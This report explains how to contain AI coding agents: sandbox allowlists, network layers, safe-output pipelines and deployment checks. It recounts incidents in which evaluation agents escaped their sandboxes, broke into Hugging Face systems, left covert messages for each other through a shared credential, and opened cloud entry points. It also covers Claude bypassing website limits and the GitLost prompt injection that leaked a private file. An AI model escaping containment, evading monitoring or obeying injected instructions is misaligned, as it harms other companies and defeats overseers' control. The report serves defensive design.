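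An allowlist limits which hosts can receive data, but not what those hosts do with it. The setting that lets Managed Agents install packages allows access to 36 hosts, eight of them for code hosting. *Claude Managed Agents Environments*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation, describes access as "per host, not per operation", so an agent that can download from GitHub can also upload to it. Hostile code can include a login for an attacker's account and upload the invoice service's code there.

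Claude Code's cloud version restricts GitHub access more tightly than a domain allowlist would, because its separate GitHub route reaches only the repositories attached to the session. Building such a route takes more work than adding a domain to the list, and each service needs its own.

A permitted site may also fetch other sites on a user's behalf. Translation and page-preview services do this, so a sandbox that can reach one of them can indirectly reach much of the web. In May 2026, agents in an OpenAI research workload had controlled access to internet content through a web cache, and they used the cache to create new content on Hugging Face.

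Many permitted sites host content that anyone can upload. An agent allowed to read public code repositories can read a prompt injection in one of them, even if it can't send anything out. Wildcards make this worse, because a pattern that covers every subdomain of a hosting company can allow access to all of its customers' sites.

Finally, the filter can incorrectly identify where data is going. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reports that a filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox could let agents send data outside the approved network. Smalley also reports that Vercel had no fix ready on October 13 and that the researchers knew of no attacks using the flaw.

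### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation reached the internet through a flawed package service that OpenAI had meant to be their only source of outside software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more active research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its technical report on the incident. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

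The agents first got out on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, while looking for answers to their test, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster (a group of machines managed together). They got from one worker to several clusters in less than 13 hours.

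Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company linked its agents to the intrusion the next day. It announced the link on July 21, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The intrusion did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

Many workloads shared one credential for the package service. Agents used it to leave messages there for agents in other tasks, without having to exploit any flaw, so tasks in separate containers could exchange files and information. A separate read-only credential for each task would have made this harder and let OpenAI see which task had written what.

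OpenAI had already tried to repair the service. On July 5, after an outage, its staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. The staff rebuilt it without the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions and brought it back early on July 6. Agents reached the internet again less than two days later and soon found another way to leave messages. Fixing the known vulnerabilities helped only briefly because the service still connected the agents to the outside.

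The evaluation gave the agents a reason to keep looking for a way out. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. Those tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The equivalent in an ordinary company is a task that requires a file the agent can't reach. It is safer to supply the file or let the agent stop and report the problem than to leave it trying for hours.

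OpenAI's customers face a lower risk than this evaluation suggests. In later experiments, using the instructions and surrounding program from OpenAI's products reduced by more than a hundredfold the model's attempts to compromise infrastructure. Some attempts still occurred, which is a reason to have limits that don't depend on the model's behavior.

### What OpenAI changed

In its redesign, OpenAI assumes that agents will eventually compromise a sandbox, a service or a whole machine. Each main change corresponds to something that went wrong in July.

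OpenAI now requires high-risk and untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. On July 19, agents used a recently published Linux kernel flaw to escape a container, take over its host machine and move to connected systems. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it would have confined the exploit to the guest.

But the container belonged to the package service, so a rule that covered only the agents' sandboxes would not have applied to it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) extends the requirement to software that could be compromised while processing a model's output, which includes a package service that agents can send requests to.

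OpenAI also enforces network limits in two independent places, at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to contact the internet directly. The network controls blocked the connection. If the only limits had been settings inside that machine, the agent could have changed them.

But the agent then reached the internet through the package service, which it was allowed to contact. Two layers add little protection if both permit the same flawed service. As an illustration, suppose each layer has a 1% chance of a usable gap in a given month, independently of the other. Both fail together with a probability of 0.01%. If both also permit a service that has a 1% chance of a usable flaw, the total becomes:

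1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.01) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.01%

The service accounts for almost all of that risk, and a third layer with the same exception would hardly change it.

OpenAI bars high-risk workloads from both direct and indirect internet access. Before July, it blocked their direct connections but let them reach shared services that had their own internet connections. Now such a workload can contact only a service that supplies stored internet content, and only if its task requires this. To enforce the rule, OpenAI has to trace what each permitted service can itself contact, just as a company traces which identities a credential can lead to.

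The supporting services needed separate treatment because they had more access than the agents they served. OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services these workloads can still reach, and reducing those services' permanent permissions. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the sandboxed agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". For a fixed set of evaluation tasks, OpenAI could probably have preinstalled most of the required packages in the image. This is harder for research tasks whose packages can't be predicted.

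The agents could also change the network itself. On July 19, they used credentials from the compromised systems to create public entry points in OpenAI's cloud, which potentially exposed part of its internal infrastructure to internet traffic. OpenAI has since added controls to stop workloads and compromised services from altering their own network boundaries or opening new routes. In a cloud, accounts can edit firewall rules, so the invented company should treat permission to edit network rules like permission to delete a database, and give it to neither the agent's account nor the build runner's.

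The response was also slow, which better boundaries would not have fixed. On June 27, a monitoring tool reported unusual network activity. Staff traced it to the evaluation, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. Under the new rules, staff must pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have called in the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

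### Removing the live internet

Problems remained after the August requirements. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks. It is better that OpenAI's own tests found these routes, but the virtual machines and network layers needed further repair months after the incident.

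On October 23, OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have live internet access during training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) connects the decision to a series of incidents. The models instead use a stored version of the web, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). *Rogue AI threat* (IANS, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the internet's security.

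OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists the company's protections as alignment, sandboxes that contain models during research, blocking safeguards and monitoring. By then, OpenAI could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A fast stop limits the damage from a long intrusion like the one in July, but a single harmful request can finish in less than 35 seconds.

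Anthropic also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October, for a different reason. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions. An agent with web access can do this without breaching its sandbox, so a stronger virtual machine would not have helped. An allowlist would have helped only if it excluded the affected sites.

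In an earlier case at Anthropic, a misunderstanding with a testing partner left an evaluation connected to the internet, and models gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic now runs a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Testing each new sandbox from the inside with a request that should be blocked would catch this kind of configuration error before the model starts work.

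### What the restrictions cost

OpenAI writes that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, as were many workloads for its upcoming Astra models. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers.

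A stored copy of the web also limits what models can learn and what tests can measure. It lacks pages published after the copy was made, and it can only imitate a site that processes payments or bookings. Anthropic learned how Claude treats real websites partly because Claude had access to them. If laboratories test only on offline copies, they may not discover how a model treats real websites until customers' agents are using the live web. Realistic imitations would recover some of that information, though a model may behave differently if it recognises them.

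The delays seem justified for laboratories that test models able to find new software flaws, because the July intrusion damaged another company and the first repair failed within two days. Those reasons are weaker for an ordinary company, whose agents have the vendor's safeguards and usually work on solvable problems. It also loses less by restricting access, because a task like the invoice fix rarely needs the live web.

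The invented company can keep agents offline by default and supply packages through storage with no outside connection. A separate job can copy approved packages into that storage each day. The job never runs agents' code or accepts their requests, so the sandboxes never contact a program that can fetch from the internet for them. If six of the 40 daily tasks need something that isn't in storage and each takes a developer five minutes to sort out, the restriction takes up half an hour of developer time a day.

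Some tasks need the web, such as finding out why an outside payment service has changed its responses. The company can let the agent fetch pages, and do nothing else, on that service's documentation site, then remove this access when the task ends. If the agent has to search widely, it should work in a sandbox without customers' data, private code or credentials, so that little can be stolen through a hostile page. The agent could still misuse a public website, so the company should also block requests that submit data and record the sites the agent visits.

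## Which steps between an agent's change and production need a separate check?

An agent's change has to leave the invented company's sandbox to reach production, however tightly the company closes the sandbox. The company can control what gets through by letting the agent only propose changes and having a separate process, with its own credential, apply them. A misled agent can then request a harmful change but can't carry it out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires this separation. It keeps write permissions out of the environment where the model runs and allows the model's requests to leave only as structured data.

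Having a second process apply the agent's changes helps only if that process checks each request against rules the agent can't alter. If it applies whatever it receives, the agent effectively has write access, with a short delay.

### The invoice fix on its way to production

The agent's own permissions stay the same throughout the invoice task, but the code it wrote gains permissions at almost every step.

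| Step | Who or what carries it out | Credential | What the agent's code can do from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the change | The agent | Read-only access to the repository | Nothing outside the sandbox |
| Open a pull request | A separate job | Permission to create branches and pull requests | Run in tests, on a machine with no cloud role |
| Deploy to staging | A deployment job | 15-minute credential for the staging copy | Use the staging service's permissions |
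| Merge | A developer, within the branch's rules | The developer's account | Run in any later job that uses the main code |
| Build the release | A build machine | Permission to upload images | Affect the image that customers will use |
| Deploy to production | A second deployment job | 15-minute credential for production | Use the production service's permissions and data |

The merge needs the closest check because later jobs automatically run whatever is on the main branch. A changed build script has no effect when a developer merges it, but the next release job runs it with permission to upload images. The production deployment needs its own check because the invoice service can read customers' records.

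### GitHub's threat model and three layers

GitHub Agentic Workflows handles the first two steps in the table. It runs a coding agent inside GitHub Actions to sort issues, investigate failed builds or propose fixes. GitHub (2026) opened it as a public preview in June. A developer describes the task in ordinary language, and a compiler turns the description into a workflow with fixed permissions. According to ITdaily's *GitHub launches Agentic Workflows for automated repository management*, GitHub does not intend the feature to replace the usual build and release pipeline.

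*Under the hood*, GitHub's explanation of the design, assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate through unintended channels and misuse the channels it has. Because the agent reads text from strangers and everything in an ordinary GitHub Actions job shares one trust domain, GitHub divides the job using three layers of protection. GitHub's *Security Architecture* lists what each layer can't prevent.

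| Layer | What it controls | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate | The virtual machine, its containers and the connections between them | A flaw in the kernel, the container software or a trusted container |
| Configuration | Which programs run, and which container receives which token | A mistaken setting, or misuse of a connection that the settings allow |
| Planning | The order of the stages and the data each may pass on | Broken isolation underneath, or a token with too many permissions |

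### A container without secrets

The agent runs in its own container, and its web traffic must go through a firewall that allows only listed domains. A separate proxy holds the key for the AI model and adds it to the agent's requests. Another container, the gateway, holds the credentials for outside tools, including the one for reading GitHub. These containers share the runner's kernel, although GitHub also offers microVMs as a preview on compatible machines.

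The proxy prevents theft of the model key, but GitHub warns that the proxy can't distinguish the agent from other code in the same container, so a malicious package could also use the key through the proxy to send requests to the model. By default, GitHub stops a run after 1,000 AI credits, worth $10, which should limit the cost of such requests.

GitHub writes that keeping all secrets from an agent involves "a fundamental trade-off between security and utility". A coding agent in an empty container has no compilers or test tools. Installing them would repeat setup the runner has already done, and the firewall would have to allow more download sites.

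As a compromise, GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the runner's disk, with selected folders covered by empty temporary ones, and confines the agent to that view. The agent can run the installed compilers but can't alter them before a later step uses them.

The weak point is any folder that nobody thought to cover. *Security Architecture* describes a version in which the agent can also write to the home and temporary folders, and many tools save their logins in the home folder, so the company should avoid logging in to anything during setup.

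### Recording changes and applying them later

To open a pull request or post a comment, the agent calls a tool that adds the request to a file. Nothing changes on GitHub yet. After the agent's run ends, a program replaces any secret values it detects in the file, and other jobs receive the file through GitHub's storage.

One of those jobs uses a second model to look for leaked secrets and malicious code. This model has no write permission, so its worst mistake is a wrong verdict. By default, it is the same kind of model as the agent, so text that misled the agent may also mislead it.

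The job with write permission applies fixed checks before it contacts GitHub. It confirms that each request has the expected form, counts the requests of each type, cleans the text, replaces links to unapproved sites and checks the target repository.

Suppose the company allows three pull requests per run, and a misled agent records four. The job refuses all four, because applying only some of them could leave the project in an inconsistent state. The agent can't get an exception by arguing for one, because the job checks only the number of pull requests.

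The limit applies to each run, so at 40 tasks a day the company's agents could still open 120 pull requests. A stranger who can start runs by opening issues could cause more. GitHub's default of one pull request per run is enough for the invoice fix, but a company that lets outsiders start runs also needs a daily limit.

The secret filter looks for exact matches to known values, so it can miss a new or encoded password. GitHub also acknowledges that an agent can produce plausible but inappropriate content while staying within all the limits. For example, a wrong formula for invoice totals would pass all these checks.

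### A permitted comment that leaked private files

In July 2026, Noma Security published GitLost, an attack on Agentic Workflows. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the researchers opened an issue in a public repository whose workflow could also read the organisation's private repositories. The agent followed instructions in the issue and posted a private project's README in a public comment.

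Separating proposal from application did not help here, because the workflow was meant to post comments. The harm came from combining broad read access with a public place to write. According to The Next Web's *'GitLost'*, Noma considered the flaw impossible to fix in code and proposed a documentation warning, which GitHub had not added at the time.

In public repositories, GitHub's default filter lets an agent see only text from owners, members and collaborators. A workflow that sorts strangers' bug reports needs a looser setting, which lets hostile text back in. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* states that the filter can't prevent leaks between repositories.

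The filter would also do little for the invoice task, because it treats everything in a private repository as approved, including a customer complaint that an employee pasted into an issue. Giving the workflow a token limited to one repository would be more reliable, since the agent then couldn't read or publish files from the others.

### Changes since March 2026

GitHub has revised the specification many times since March, and version 1.29.8, dated October 1, is still a working draft. Some revisions tighten the separation, while others let agents do more without a person involved.

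On March 29, GitHub divided the agents' saved memory by how much it trusts the material each run may read. A run can use notes from more trusted runs but can't write to them. The rule doesn't cover ordinary build caches like the one at Cline.

In July, GitHub added an option to give each type of change a separate, narrow token, so that the code that posts comments can't also start workflows. In August, it changed the write job to measure the size of each change and ignore the agent's figure. September's revisions stop an agent from choosing which issue to label or update unless the developer has allowed it. They also list leaks of private data to public places as a threat. By default, private workflows now have restrictions on writing to public places, and strict mode rejects any workflow that turns these restrictions off.

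At the first preview, ITdaily reported that an agent's pull requests always needed human approval before merging, but since April the specification has included an experimental option to merge them automatically once the required checks and reviews are complete. This option never merges into a protected branch or the repository's default branch, which is usually the main one. The receiving branch must also have its own open pull request, so the agent's change needs another decision before it reaches the main code.

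In August, GitHub also started letting agents request approval for workflow runs that are waiting for it. The write job checks that the workflow is on a list and that the pull request is authorised and doesn't touch protected files. The invented company should leave this option off for any workflow that has secrets, because the pause may be the only time a person looks at the code before it runs.

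### Controls after the company accepts a change

Once a change has passed review, the company can still limit what happens if the review was wrong.

| Control | Harm it stops | Harm it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Protected branch | An agent changes the main code directly | A harmful change that meets the branch's conditions |
| Environment approval | A job deploys from the wrong branch or at the wrong time | A faulty release that looks normal to the approver |
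| Signed build record | Someone substitutes an image built elsewhere | Harmful source code, or a compromised build machine |
| Gradual release | A fault reaches every customer at once | A rare fault, or one that appears later |
| Automatic rollback | A visible fault continues for hours | Data already changed or sent |
| Deletion delay | A mistaken deletion becomes permanent | Theft, and data overwritten without a deletion |

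A protected branch accepts only changes that meet set conditions, such as passing tests and having approval from someone other than the author. GitHub now also lets a project block changes when too little of the code has tests. The agent must not be able to edit these rules. It also must not share a developer's login, because it could then approve its own work.

If the company requires approval for its production environment, the deployment job waits and receives no production credential until someone approves it. GitHub now also checks an environment's branch rule against the code version that runs, so the name of a pull request's branch no longer determines whether the job gets the environment's secrets (GitHub, *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). In March 2026, GitHub announced plans to tie secrets to particular branches, environments or workflows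 (GitHub, 2026).

A signed build record, also called provenance, identifies the source code, workflow and build service that produced an image. It includes the image's hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the image. Before deploying, the production job checks the signature and the hash, and confirms that the record lists the company's own release workflow. This check could have exposed Cline's unauthorised release. It would not detect a release that Cline's own workflow had built from altered cache files, because the build record would be genuine.

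Gradual release sends a small share of the work to the new version first. Suppose the invoice service handles 10,000 invoices a day, spread evenly, and the new version gets 5% of them for an hour. It then processes about 21 invoices instead of 417. If the agent's fix miscalculates one invoice in 50, the chance that at least one of those 21 is wrong is:

1 − 0.98^21 ≈ 35%

The trial would therefore miss the fault about two times in three. The company would have to process 149 invoices, which takes about seven hours, to have a 95% chance of including a wrong one. The company also needs a check that detects wrong totals, since the service can run without errors and still charge the wrong amount.

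Automatic rollback restores the previous image when errors or delays exceed a set limit. The agent should not control that limit, or a faulty change could raise it. Rollback can't recall a sent invoice or restore a deleted database column. The company can add a new database structure in one release and remove the old one only after the new version has worked for a few weeks.

A deletion delay, such as Railway's 48 hours, can run out before anyone notices the mistake. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone returns to work. A company needs either a longer delay or an alert that reaches someone at the weekend. The credential used to request a deletion must not also allow its holder to shorten the delay, or misuse of that one credential could make the loss permanent.

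### What a reviewer can miss

Reviewers tire of frequent requests, and even careful reviewers see only part of a change's effect. The diff for the invoice fix may show one new package name, but not the thousands of lines in that package or the service's existing permissions. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists a default limit of 100 changed files per pull request, far more than most people can read closely. The company could set the limit at ten for ordinary bug fixes.

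Some changes, like the one to the build script above, take effect only after approval, when a later job runs them. The older edition of GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes how a project can refuse an agent's changes to package lists, agent instruction files and repository security settings, or turn them into an issue for a person to handle. GitHub's *Safe Update Specification* (2026) sets out when changes to an agent workflow's secrets, actions or triggers need review.

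Approval can also come too late. The GitHub Actions trigger pull_request_target starts a job with access to the main repository's token, secrets and cache. If the job downloads and runs the proposed code, that code can use all of them before anyone has reviewed it. GitHub (2026) identifies this as the root cause of several supply-chain incidents. Since June, the newest version of GitHub's standard download step has blocked the common forms of this mistake, and GitHub scheduled December 2 as the date to start blocking the trigger by default in public repositories.

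An approval should apply to one exact version of the code and, for production, to one image hash. If the agent changes anything afterwards, the approval should lapse. The approver should also see how the new version differs from the one now in production, including changes to packages, the database and permissions, instead of only the agent's summary.

### When to use a rule and when to ask a person

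GitHub's specification says that manual approval creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation, but its project page advises users to review generated changes before merging. Both positions make sense if a company chooses a check that suits each decision.

A fixed rule is better when a program can fully verify the condition, such as the number of pull requests, the target environment or the image's signature. The rule gives the same answer every time, and a persuasive description can't change it. A person needs to decide when the answer depends on what the company wants, or when a mistake would be hard to reverse. For example, a rule can't determine whether a customer with two discount codes should get both discounts unless someone has already set the policy.

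If rules pass 36 of the company's 40 daily changes and send four to a person, that person can spend half an hour on each and finish in two hours. Reviewing all 40 for ten minutes each would take more than three times as long and give the risky changes less attention. The rules will sometimes pass a change that a person would have questioned, so the company should also review a few of the 36 at random.

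### Letting agents deploy without approval

The 2026 evidence from teams that use little or no approval is thin. In GitHub's preview announcement, James Hoare of Marks & Spencer says that engineering work that once took hours now takes agents minutes, and Alex Devkar of Carvana praises the controls for changes across several repositories. GitHub chose these customers to promote its product, and neither reports failure rates or describes agents releasing to production on their own. In the same announcement, May Walter of the software company Hud.io says that the hard part is trusting an agent enough to merge its pull request, not getting it to open one.

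The invented company can gather its own evidence. GitHub's preview mode shows the actions an agent would have taken, without carrying them out. The company can allow staging deployments without approval because it can rebuild the staging copy. For production, it can start with changes that are easy to reverse, such as the wording of a help page, and keep the gradual release and rollback.

If 300 such releases cause no harm, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate of harmful releases is below 1%. That would take about eight days at 40 releases a day. To show a rate below 0.1%, it would need 3,000 harmless releases, or 75 days. Both figures assume that someone would notice the harm, and that the model and the kind of task stay the same. A good record on help pages therefore doesn't justify unreviewed changes to invoice totals, and the company should start counting again when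 it switches models.
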